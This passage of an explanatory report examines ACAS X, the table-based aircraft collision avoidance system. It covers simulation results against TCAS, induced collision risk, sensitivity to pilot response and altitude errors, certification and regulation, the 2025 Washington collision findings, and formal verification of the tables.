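The recorded alerts all came from TCAS, so they are a poor test of whether ACAS X alerts where TCAS would not. In this respect they favour ACAS X. EUROCONTROL later avoided this problem by selecting radar encounters in which either system alerted in simulation.

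An encounter model can also leave out dangers that are missing or badly represented in its data. According to EUROCONTROL, the previous European model did not adequately account for encounters like the one at Überlingen.

### The parallel-approach failure

In a 2012 article, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that, after six rounds of testing, ACAS X alerted 40% less often than TCAS overall. It issued 56% fewer advisories when aircraft passed with a planned vertical separation of 500 ft, and 78% fewer when the planned separation was 1,000 ft. The article gives the reduction in collision risk as 47% in one place and 54% in another. Its risk ratios, 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, imply a reduction of 46%.

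On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of 38%. The designers had left these approaches out of the model because two aircraft descending side by side are in little danger unless somebody makes a mistake. But they are common and accounted for 12% of the TCAS alerts recorded in the United States. A collision avoidance system has no information about what pilots and controllers intend, including whether the neighbouring aircraft is meant to stay on its own approach.

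The optimisation had worked correctly, but its model did not include parallel approaches. Penalising alerts more heavily everywhere might have reduced the needless ones here but weakened protection elsewhere. The team instead computed a separate table, which became ACAS Xo. The crew selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and the system uses the Xo table for that aircraft and the ordinary Xa table for all others. Some operators had been switching off TCAS resolution advisories during parallel approaches because alerts were so frequent, which left them without that protection if the other aircraft strayed.

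### What the nine iterations changed

All nine versions in the fifteen-month programme had a much lower simulated collision risk than TCAS. Much of the work went into making the advisories acceptable to pilots and controllers.

The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall, but they issued more of the most disruptive advisories, which are commands to climb or descend. In response, the team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a new penalty that depended on the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. The new penalty was small for telling a slowly climbing aircraft to level off and large for telling a level aircraft to climb. Over the next six iterations, milder advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents. The final version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

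Reversals were a worse problem. The first version issued nearly five times as many as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter. By the end, ACAS X reversed 68% less often than TCAS according to the paper's text, or 65% according to its summary table. It also went from issuing 54% more crossing advisories than TCAS to issuing 53% fewer.

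Holland and colleagues also report the overall alert rate inconsistently. They give the reduction compared with TCAS as 59% in the abstract and summary table, but 50% in the text. Either reduction is large, but it applies to the recorded encounters, which are biased towards situations in which TCAS alerts.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a strong advisory and weakens it later. In the same simulations, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

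### Collisions the system causes

An induced NMAC is one that happens only because the system intervened. An unresolved NMAC would have happened without the system and still happens with it. Holland and colleagues give the following risk ratios for the last iteration, based on the US encounter model:

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Induced | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Unresolved | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

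The two TCAS components add up to slightly less than the stated total. The total for ACAS X is 59% lower than for TCAS.

In a set of encounters that would produce 100,000 NMACs if no aircraft had a collision avoidance system, ACAS X would fail to prevent about 670 and would cause about 810 new ones. It would prevent more than 99% of the original NMACs, but it would have caused more than half of those that still occurred.

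An advisory can cause an NMAC even when it is the best available choice. Suppose the sensors show a situation in which 10% of encounters lead to an NMAC if the system does nothing, and 1% do if it issues an advisory. The system should alert. But 90 out of 100 such encounters would have ended safely without an advisory, and the one NMAC that still occurs may be among those 90. For example, the intruder might have passed safely below if the advisory had not sent the ownship down into its path.

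The prototype's cost function assigns the same cost of 1 to every NMAC, whether or not the system caused it. If the remaining costs are equal, the optimisation therefore favours inducing one NMAC whenever this prevents more than one other. However, Holland and colleagues say that induced NMACs usually receive more attention in the analysis, and the European criteria for ACAS Xa separately require that induced risk not increase.

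Stroeve studied which encounters lead to induced NMACs, using a development version of ACAS Xa and four sets of artificial encounters between equipped aircraft. The table below covers encounters that would have ended without an NMAC if neither aircraft had carried a collision avoidance system.

| What the aircraft do | Induced NMACs per million, TCAS | Induced NMACs per million, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
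| Fly straight | 0 | 0 |
| Turn | 168 | 10 |
| Change vertical rate | 85 | 122 |
| Turn and change vertical rate | 338 | 485 |

ACAS Xa was much better when aircraft only turned, and worse when they changed their vertical rate. The encounter sets do not reflect how common each kind is in real traffic, so the results cannot be combined into an overall risk.

### European tests of later versions

The FAA continued to revise the logic after 2013, and European researchers tested successive versions. SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, published a summary in 2019, the year after the first ACAS Xa standard appeared. If every airliner carried the latest version, Run 15.4, collision risk in European airspace would be 16% lower than with TCAS. Alerts would fall by 90% in encounters where one aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from another that is flying level.

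The summary also lists concerns that the researchers sent to the FAA. Run 15.4 issued more crossing advisories, more strengthened advisories and more complicated sequences than TCAS, and it could reverse its advisory three times in one encounter. In 2013 the US team had reported 53% fewer crossings and 98% fewer complicated sequences, and had blocked repeated reversals with an infinite penalty. The European tests used a later version of the logic and different encounters, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the change. SESAR warned that the benefits of ACAS Xa would depend more than TCAS's on crews following advisories exactly.

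Another concern was that ACAS Xa seldom weakens an advisory, as the 2013 figures had already shown. An aircraft may therefore move further from its assigned altitude than necessary, and could come close to a third aircraft.

EUROCONTROL tested a revised version of the standard in 2022. These were the main results, compared with TCAS Version 7.1:

- The overall risk ratio was between 3.7% and 4.2%, against about 4.9% for TCAS. This is an improvement of 16% to 24%. The larger figure applies when intruders broadcast their satellite-derived positions, which ACAS Xa can use.
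- When both aircraft had a system and one pilot ignored it, the risk was about 47% lower.
- The number of resolution advisories fell by about 60%.
- Induced risk was about 19% lower against intruders that broadcast their positions. Against other intruders there was no statistically significant difference.

These safety gains are much smaller than the 59% that the US team reported in 2013, but the logic, airspace and encounter models all differed. Even the risk ratio of TCAS varies between studies: 9.0% in the 2012 article, 3.6% in 2013 and 4.9% in Europe. Risk ratios can therefore be used to compare two systems in the same simulation, but not to compare results from different studies.

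ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in one altitude band, between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. The analysts traced the extra risk to encounters in which both aircraft were climbing or both were descending. ACAS Xa sometimes instructed one of them to level off after crossing the other's altitude, which brought them together. The added risk was small compared with the overall benefit, since either system is very effective when both aircraft are equipped, with a risk ratio below 0.2%. EUROCONTROL needed 6.6 million simulated encounters in this band to measure the added risk.

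ACAS Xa also failed one of the criteria that SESAR had classed as essential, which was to give a corrective advisory in at least 95% of very close encounters. In en-route airspace, an encounter is very close if the aircraft pass within one nautical mile and 600 ft of each other. Of 86 such encounters in the radar data, TCAS gave no corrective advisory in 2 and ACAS Xa gave none in 13. All 13 involved aircraft that were converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harmful effect on collision risk. The American and European standards groups discussed the result and accepted it in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. EUROCONTROL recommended telling pilots that some very close encounters will not trigger an advisory.

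### When pilots and sensors depart from the model

Most of these results assume that pilots respond to advisories in the standard way the TCAS logic also assumes, but few of the pilots recorded around Boston did. Stroeve cites a later analysis of 80,955 US encounters between 2008 and 2016, in which pilots responded to only 62% of initial climb and descend advisories.

In his own simulations, whether both pilots responded mattered far more than which system they used. In encounters that involved changes of vertical rate and would otherwise have ended in an NMAC, ACAS Xa failed 0.16% of the time when both pilots responded and 1.5% when one did not. The figures for TCAS were 0.18% and 2.1%. When the aircraft were also turning and one pilot did not respond, ACAS Xa failed more often than TCAS, 4.0% of the time against 3.3%.

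A slow response can be more dangerous than none. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, gives an example with two descending aircraft that both carry ACAS Xa. They pass 659 ft apart vertically if both pilots respond in the standard way, and 450 ft apart if one ignores the system. But if that pilot instead responds late, the system reverses its advisory just as the aircraft begins to follow the original one. The other aircraft has meanwhile started to climb, and the two have a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

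Altitude errors raise a similar problem. Validation studies usually simulate an encounter once with perfect altitude readings, then add a random error to the final vertical separation. This assumes that the error does not affect which advisories the system issues. Stroeve instead included the errors throughout the simulation, where a small error can change the advisory from a climb to a descent. In encounters with turns or changes of vertical rate, the estimated probability of an NMAC rose by 6% to 8% for TCAS and by 10% to 63% for ACAS Xa. The 63% rise, from about 40 to 66 NMACs per million, was in encounters with turns only, where ACAS Xa very rarely fails.

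van Beek (2021), in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reached a similar conclusion with the same simulation software. ACAS Xa generally had a lower probability of an NMAC than TCAS, but it was more sensitive to pilots who did not respond, pilots who responded late, and errors in measured altitude. Making any one of these twice as bad roughly doubled the probability for ACAS Xa.

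Stroeve suggests that the tuning process may be responsible. The designers repeatedly adjusted the costs to improve the results of simulations that treated altitude errors in the simpler way, so the logic may have become too closely fitted to those simulations. He did not test this explanation, which would require tuning a table with the errors included and comparing it with the existing one. Outsiders would struggle to do this, because the published standard contains neither the decision model nor the costs behind the tables. He therefore argues that the tests used for approval should be independent enough of those used for tuning.

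## How were the tables approved for use, and what does the approval rest on?

Committees of manufacturers and aviation authorities adopted the ACAS X tables as part of an industry standard, and regulators then accepted equipment that meets it. A manufacturer has to show that its unit gives the advisories the standard specifies, but not that those advisories are good. The evidence that they are good comes from simulations, expert reviews and flight tests of the policy itself.

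### From flight tests to standards

Lincoln Laboratory tuned the airliner version in nine iterations before its flight test in August 2013. In late 2014, NASA flew a prototype of ACAS Xu on Ikhana, its research version of the Predator B drone. Flight tests show whether the system works with real sensors, radio links and aircraft, which a simulation can only approximate. But they cannot measure collision risk, because nobody can fly enough encounters.

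Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write the standards together. They published the standard for ACAS Xa and Xo in October 2018 as DO-385 and ED-256. The standard for ACAS Xu followed in December 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275, and the one for sXu in 2022. According to the summary of a December 2019 committee meeting (RTCA, 2020), the last steps planned for ACAS Xu were to review the system's final performance in March 2020, release the draft for comment, and deal with the comments in June.

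### What the standard contains

In ACAS X, tables replaced the written logic for the central choice of advisory, but a great deal of other written logic remains. According to Stroeve, the TCAS II standard defines the system's logic in 744 pages of diagrams. The ACAS Xa standard takes 489 pages, which contain 362 algorithms in the programming language Julia. These algorithms track nearby aircraft, look up the costs in the tables, add the online costs and coordinate with other aircraft. The tables are separate data files of 80 MB, which only RTCA distributes. ACAS Xu has 582 algorithms on 764 pages, and its tables take up 5 GB.

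Christensen and colleagues report that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, which is enough to hold the ACAS Xa tables but not the larger ACAS Xu tables.

The standard leaves out the decision model and the costs, so a manufacturer can reproduce the policy but not recompute it. Outsiders can still test how it behaves. NTT Data and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR wrote their own version of the ACAS Xa software for EUROCONTROL, and Stroeve used it in his simulations.

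RTCA requires every unit to meet its interoperability rules, but a manufacturer may depart from other requirements that stem from the design behind the standard if it provides evidence that its alternative performs equally well. On its face, this could allow a unit that stores the policy in some form other than a table, but the manufacturer would have to convince the authority that the two are equivalent.

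### What a manufacturer has to show

The FAA approves equipment of this kind under a technical standard order, which sets the minimum requirements for one type of device. Maggard dates the order for ACAS Xa and Xo, TSO-C219, to February 2020. Approval of the device does not cover its installation in a particular type of aircraft, which needs a separate approval. The evidence behind a working unit therefore comes from several places:

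| Question | Main evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy choose good advisories? | Simulated encounters, flight tests, expert review | The FAA's programme, EUROCONTROL and the standards committees |
| Does the unit give the advisories in the standard? | Test cases with reference outputs | The manufacturer |
| Did the developers build the software carefully enough? | Records of design, review and testing under DO-178C | The manufacturer |
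| Does the unit work in this type of aircraft? | Installation data and tests | Whoever applies to install it |

A unit can pass every conformity test and still contain a bad policy. For example, the early ACAS X table alerted too often on parallel approaches, and would have done so even in a perfectly built unit.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for developing airborne software, has five levels, based on how much harm a software failure could cause. The FAA classes a wrong or missing resolution advisory as "hazardous", the second most serious category, and a false one as "major". Maggard says that software must therefore meet Level B, the second strictest, if its failure could cause a wrong or missing advisory with no warning to the crew. At this level, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and the tests must run every statement in the code and both outcomes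 of every decision.

These checks reveal little about a table. The same few lines of code read every entry, so a test can run every line while reading only a tiny fraction of the numbers. DO-178C therefore has separate provisions for "parameter data", meaning files that change what the software does without changing the code. The developer has to show that the code handles these files properly and that their contents are correct. For ACAS X, "correct" can only mean identical to the file from RTCA, because the manufacturer has no model to check the numbers against.

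Replacing the table with a neural network would raise further questions about approval. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance processes only up to Level C, one level below what ACAS Xa requires.

Approval also has to cover units that fail without anyone noticing. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided head-on over Brazil. The Embraer's pilots had not realised that their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither aircraft received an advisory, and everyone on the Boeing died. The FAA later put more emphasis on silent failures in its guidance. It still tolerates a higher probability of failure than it normally would for one this severe, because pilots can look out of the window and controllers also keep aircraft apart. Maggard notes that some applicants still classify a silent loss of TCAS as minor, or as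 having no effect on safety.

### The rules that allow ACAS X

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, accepted ACAS Xa and Xo as an alternative to TCAS Version 7.1 from November 2022, in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022). ICAO justified the change with simulations in which ACAS Xa lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20%, which is consistent with EUROCONTROL's figures. However, Stroeve's criticism of how validation studies handle altitude errors applies to both of the main studies he cites, the FAA's from 2018 and EUROCONTROL's from 2022. The evidence for approval may therefore overstate how well ACAS Xa copes with these errors.

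For TCAS, the rules list warning times of 15 to 35 seconds for resolution advisories and specify how much earlier a traffic advisory may come. Because ACAS X uses a computed policy, it has no such list of thresholds, and the amendment requires only that its traffic advisories come early enough for the crew to prepare.

Other requirements apply to both systems. Every unit installed since January 2014 must check whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If it isn't, the unit must use the aircraft's observed vertical rate instead of assuming compliance. The TCAS Version 7 units in the Überlingen collision lacked this check. Regulators can impose this requirement on ACAS X without knowing anything about the values in its table.

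In Europe, EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) recommended allowing airlines to use ACAS Xa voluntarily. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) followed in February 2025 and took effect on 10 March. It requires either TCAS II Version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or are permitted to carry more than 19 passengers. The requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft. The regulation does not mention ACAS Xo, and EASA said in 2024 that nobody had yet assessed ACAS Xo for European airspace.

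US rules require large turbine-powered airliners to carry TCAS II Version 7.0 or later, or an equivalent system. In 2023, Maggard confirmed that both TCAS II Version 7.1 and ACAS Xa meet this requirement. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, but airlines may keep using the types it had already approved.

### Who has fitted it

Airlines are allowed to fit ACAS Xa, but none appear to have done so. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (June 2026), a trade press article, reports that no systems were yet in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. AIN's account is more convincing because it draws on an interview with Cam Morast, a product manager at ACSS, which seems to be the only major avionics company making ACAS X equipment. Morast said ACSS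 would certify an ACAS Xa unit once rules required it.

Those rules may take a long time to have any effect. Morast says the FAA requires ACAS Xa only on aeroplanes with an entirely new type certificate, not on new versions of existing models, so he expects it to enter service between 2035 and 2040. According to AIN, airlines also tend to resist upgrades that no rule requires, and their existing TCAS units remain legal.

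ACAS Xu may come into use sooner, although its standard is newer, because drones need a substitute for a pilot who can look out of the window and have no installed TCAS units to replace. ACSS is working on ACAS Xu with Northrop Grumman and Lockheed and plans to certify it in 2027. Reliable Robotics, which is developing uncrewed cargo aeroplanes, plans to combine ACAS Xu with a radar so that it can also avoid aircraft without transponders. The FAA has updated its order for such radars. According to Reliable Robotics' chief executive, quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*, the order now includes a class designed to support ACAS Xu.

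ACAS Xr is further behind. EUROCONTROL had expected a standard in 2025, but the system was still in development in January 2026. ACSS hopes to certify a version around 2029.

### Replacing a table

The table in a unit is fixed. It does not learn from the aircraft's encounters, and an airline cannot adjust it. Because the table is a data file, engineers can replace it without rewriting the code, as long as the new file has the same structure. Adding an advisory or a variable requires changing the code too.

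Even a change to the data alone requires action by several organisations. RTCA and EUROCAE revise the standard, the FAA and EASA update the orders that refer to it, and the manufacturer obtains approval for the changed equipment. These steps can overlap. At the December 2019 meeting, the FAA's certification and programme offices asked the RTCA committee to consider a change to ACAS Xa. If the committee agreed, the FAA would include the change in its upcoming order, and RTCA would add it to the next revision of the standard.

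The standard has already needed corrections. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) appeared less than a year after the original and fixed problems found in the first implementations. At the request of EASA and the FAA, it also included changes prompted by comments in its first open consultation. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023), a full revision, incorporated these corrections and other proposals, some from work on the other ACAS X variants. In September 2023, the FAA was still reviewing an updated order.

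Almost five years passed between the original standard and the full revision, not much less than the six years TCAS Version 7.1 took. The comparison is loose, because the revision involved more than the tables and no airline was waiting for an urgent fix. But it suggests that faster computation does little to shorten the whole process. Most of the time goes into testing a new policy and getting several organisations to accept it.

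### Who acts on the advisory

In an airliner with ACAS Xa, the pilot flies the manoeuvre, as with TCAS. Pilots are trained to obey a resolution advisory immediately, although the recordings in the previous sections show that many do not. Some Airbus autopilots can fly a TCAS advisory themselves, which removes the pilot's delay.

ACAS Xu has to work with a remote pilot or with an automatic response. Besides last-minute resolution advisories, it gives earlier guidance on which headings and altitudes to avoid so that a collision risk does not develop. A remote pilot receives this guidance over a radio link, may have to consult air traffic control, and then sends a command back.

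Stroeve simulated how the delay affects a drone that follows the earlier guidance. In one encounter, another aircraft approaches from the right at the same speed, on a path perpendicular to the drone's. With a total delay of 12 seconds, the drone turns left and right three times before passing in front of the other aircraft, and flies an extra 5.1 km. With a delay of 1 second, which represents an automatic response, the swings are smaller and the detour is 3.7 km.

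When the paths meet at 45 degrees and the speeds are equal, the drone never gets past the other aircraft. It turns away, steers back towards its route as soon as the guidance allows, and has to turn away again. Stroeve found the same behaviour with shorter delays, so a faster response does not always help. If both aircraft carry ACAS Xu and follow its guidance, they can push each other further and further off course.

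The aircraft in the 45-degree example stay 1.4 km apart, so the immediate problem is that the drone cannot continue its flight. The result also depends on the simulated pilot, who keeps trying to return to the planned route. A real pilot might slow down or pass behind the other aircraft. An automatic system would need another way to resolve the encounter, since the guidance alone does not provide one. Stroeve also points out that too few radar recordings of drones existed to build a proper encounter model, so the developers of ACAS Xu relied on models of manned aircraft.

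### Monitoring in service

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft can report it to radar stations on the ground. Researchers learned from these reports that pilots often respond slowly or not at all. Monitoring can also reveal faults in approved equipment. ICAO describes false advisories that some TCAS units issued when they switched from listening for other aircraft to interrogating them. Manufacturers and regulators corrected the fault with service bulletins and an airworthiness directive, which makes a repair compulsory.

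If a country runs a monitoring programme and allows ACAS Xa, ICAO expects it to update the software that interprets these messages and to train its investigators in how the new system works. There will be no ACAS Xa flights to monitor until airlines install the system. All the performance figures for ACAS Xa come from simulations, and nobody has yet checked them against everyday flying.

The most important findings of 2025 and 2026 come from the collision of a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) presented the analysis of the jet's systems to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The jet's TCAS gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision.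 As designed, it gave no resolution advisory, because it blocks them below 900 ft during a descent to avoid needless alerts near the ground.

The NTSB then simulated the accident with ACAS X. ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude limits as TCAS, so it would not have issued a climb advisory. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 ft, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. In another simulation, they left the jet's TCAS unchanged and gave the helicopter a development version of ACAS Xr, which reduced the risk by more than half.

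The altitude limit is one of the online costs, so lowering it might not require a new table, but it would let the system act in situations where TCAS never has. The simulations covered the circumstances of one accident, so they do not show how many needless alerts a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it could lower the limit safely and, if so, to require the change.

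The NTSB also recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must currently carry TCAS, and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once its standard exists. The Air Current, an aviation news service, notes that the NTSB had never recommended requiring ACAS X before.

Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can show them to the pilot, but doesn't give instructions to climb or descend. On 7 December 2026, congressional negotiators announced a compromise bill. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), it would require military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace to carry systems that help pilots locate nearby traffic, except on high-security missions. The two earlier bills behind the negotiations proposed only preliminary steps on ACAS X. AIN reports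 that one called for a committee to consider whether more types of aircraft should carry ACAS Xa, and the other for an FAA action plan.

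## What has been formally proved about the tables themselves?

No ACAS X table can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them. For each advisory, however, researchers have proved that following it prevents a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in specific situations, provided that both aircraft move in certain simple ways. They then checked a development version of the ACAS Xa table against these results at 649 billion points. At about 2% of the points, the table's advisory failed the check although another advisory would have passed. Other researchers have calculated how often an early policy fails within its own probabilistic model, or searched simulations for the most likely failures.

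### Why an optimal table still needs checking

A policy with the lowest average cost can still lead to avoidable collisions, as in the small example earlier, where it issued fewer alerts at the expense of a higher risk. The policy is also optimal only for the model's grid of values and one-second steps, while real aircraft move continuously.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore used a separate model to judge the table. The model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes such as a new advisory, and it contains no probabilities or costs.

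| | Model used to compute the table | Model used in the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Time and position | One-second steps on a grid | Continuous |
| Intruder | Accelerates at random | Flies in a straight line at constant speed |
| Ownship after an advisory | Accelerates at a set rate after a delay | Moves vertically in any way that complies |
| Question | Which advisory has the lowest average cost? | Can any permitted motion lead to an NMAC? |

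The proofs also assume that the ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed, that the system knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly, and that there is only one intruder, which has no collision avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues defend these large simplifications by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle that case.

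### The safe region for one advisory

If the ownship is climbing and the system advises "do not climb", the pilot in the model reduces the climb rate at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft is level, and may then stay level or descend. The path that only just complies, slowing at exactly a quarter of g and then staying level, lies above every other permitted path.

An intruder is therefore safe if it is more than 100 ft above this path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. The starting positions that meet this condition are part of the safe region for "do not climb".

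The calculation is easiest from the intruder's point of view. Once the ownship is level, the height it has gained relative to the intruder after t seconds is:

z(t) = f t + (v − f)² / 2a

Here v is the ownship's initial climb rate relative to the intruder, f is the relative climb rate once the ownship is level, and a is a quarter of g, or 8.05 ft/s². The last term is the extra height gained while the climb slows.

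If the intruder is descending, a level ownship keeps gaining height relative to it. The tightest moment is then the last one at which the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. With a starting distance r and a closing speed c, that moment comes after (r + 500)/c seconds. If the ownship has levelled off by then, the intruder's starting height above it, h, must satisfy:

h > f (r + 500)/c + (v − f)² / 2a + 100

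The full definition for an immediate response has six conditions of this kind. The advisory, the speeds of the aircraft and the distance between them determine which conditions apply.

### A "do not climb" that leads to a near miss

Jeannin and colleagues found an encounter in which the table's advisory fails this test. Two aircraft fly head-on, 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft/s. The intruder is 600 ft above the ownship and descending at 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min), while the ownship is climbing at 33 ft/s (1,980 ft/min). The table's advisory is "do not climb".

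If both aircraft carry on as they are, they come within 500 ft horizontally after 17.5 seconds. The ownship gains 58 ft of height on the intruder every second, or 1,015 ft in that time, so by then it is 415 ft above the intruder and there is no NMAC.

If the pilot obeys at once, the ownship levels off after about 4 seconds. By the time the aircraft pass each other at 20 seconds, the vertical gap has shrunk by 25 × 20 + 68 = 568 ft, leaving the intruder only 32 ft above the ownship. The formula also shows that "do not climb" is unsafe here, because the intruder would have to start more than 25 × 4,500/200 + 33²/16.1 + 100 = 730 ft above the ownship, and it starts 600 ft above.

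The advisory "Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" would have been safe. Even if the pilot immediately reduced the climb rate to exactly 1,500 ft/min, the ownship would be 275 ft above the intruder when they came within 500 ft horizontally, and the gap would keep growing.

### From geometry to proof

To prove that the regions are correct, Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. They described an encounter as a short program that repeats any number of times:

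1. The system keeps its current advisory or switches to any advisory whose safe region contains the intruder.
2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies.
3. The aircraft move for any length of time.

They proved that if the encounter starts in a safe region, no run of this program reaches a near mid-air collision (NMAC). To do this, they showed that the intruder stays inside the safe region as long as the pilot complies.

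A definition that begins "at every time t" suits this proof but is slow to evaluate at billions of points. The team therefore also wrote explicit formulas like the one above and proved that they describe the same region. They had first tried to prove the explicit formulas correct directly, which was much harder. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that derives explicit formulas automatically.

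Other theorems extend the result to more realistic encounters. One allows for a delay before the pilot responds, during which the ownship may accelerate vertically in the wrong direction, up to a limit. "Clear of conflict" then counts as safe if some other advisory would still be safe when the system can next issue one.

Another theorem covers aircraft that are not flying head-on. Because neither aircraft turns, the intruder follows a straight line relative to the ownship. If that line passes more than 500 ft to one side of the ownship, there can be no NMAC. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a narrower danger zone. If the line passes 300 ft to one side, for example, the zone extends √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft in each direction along the line instead of 500 ft.

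### Safeable advisories

The ACAS X designers objected to the team's first results because they thought the test was too strict. It counted an advisory as safe only if following it forever would prevent an NMAC. But ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, or none, and issues a stronger one only if the danger grows, so many of the failures were false alarms.

Jeannin and colleagues responded by defining an advisory as safeable if it is already safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test a climb advisory, they calculate the lowest and highest paths the ownship could follow until the next advisory takes effect. The advisory passes if the strongest available climb from the lowest path would keep the ownship above the intruder, or if the strongest available descent from the highest path would keep it below.

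The proof shows that an ownship that follows only safeable advisories never has an NMAC in the model. It does not show that the system can always find another safeable advisory when it needs one, although the regions were designed with that in mind.

In one case that fails this weaker test, the table's advice actually leaves the ownship with no safe option later. The aircraft are 1,500 ft apart and closing at only 90 ft/s. The intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent. The strongest descent it can advise later is 2,500 ft/min, still slower than the intruder's, and the aircraft stay within 500 ft horizontally for about 7 seconds. By the time the pilot could respond to a reversal, it would be too late to climb past the intruder. Advising "do not descend" or "climb"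 at the start would have left a safe option.

### Comparing the table with the regions

The comparison used Run 13, a development version of ACAS Xa that predates the 2018 standard. The system combines a horizontal table of 698,819 points with a vertical table of about 38 million. Together they produce 648,591,384,375 combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. The theorems let the team use a few lines of arithmetic, rather than a simulation, to check whether the advisory for each combination is safe. In the 2016 study, the checks took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

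A point counts as a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the test and another advisory would pass. If no advisory would pass, the point is unresolvable and is not a counterexample.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, tested whether advisories were safe. They found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of all points) with a pilot delay of 3 seconds, and 15.6 billion (2.4%) with no delay. The remaining points, about 97.7%, include the unresolvable ones, so not all of them are safe.

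The 2016 paper reports almost the same number of counterexamples, between 14.8 and 15.5 billion, but from a check of only the roughly 196 billion points with no previous advisory. That would make the rate about 8%. Neither percentage measures the risk of collision, because the grid gives very rare encounters the same weight as common ones.

Far fewer advisories failed the safeable test. The 2016 study tested 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration and found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14% of all points. A longer delay sometimes reduced the number of counterexamples, but only because more points became unresolvable.

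### What the counterexamples were

Some advisories steered the ownship into an NMAC that would not otherwise have happened, as in the worked case. Others had no apparent benefit, because they ruled out vertical rates that would have avoided the intruder and allowed some that would not. In other cases, the table gave no advisory when one was needed, such as when an intruder 150 ft away horizontally was 1,000 ft above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min.

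Not every counterexample is a mistake. The regions are cautious, so an advisory can fail the test even when no collision is possible. The table also accounts for aircraft leveling off, which the straight-line model does not. An aircraft with a high vertical rate may be more likely to level off than to keep climbing or descending, and then waiting can be the better choice.

The ACAS X team turned many of the counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many of them with later advisories. Others led to changes. One, much like the worked case, was caused mainly by an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and the designers began to improve that part of the system. They had already found the behaviour in the worked case through their own simulations and were correcting it in a later version.

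Jeannin and colleagues also proposed building the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could heavily penalise unsafe advisories when computing the table, or they could replace or penalise them in flight. The two teams were still discussing these options in 2015.

### What the comparison leaves out

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because it covers only the grid points. Between grid points, the system averages the costs at neighbouring points and can choose an advisory that is best at none of them. Suppose "climb" costs 0 at one point and 10 at the next, "descend" costs 10 and 0, and "level off" costs 4 at both. Halfway between the points, "climb" and "descend" each cost 5 and "level off" still costs 4, so the system chooses "level off", which checking the two points would not have tested.

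The comparison also ignores online costs. The theorems apply to any version of the table, but a new version needs a new comparison.

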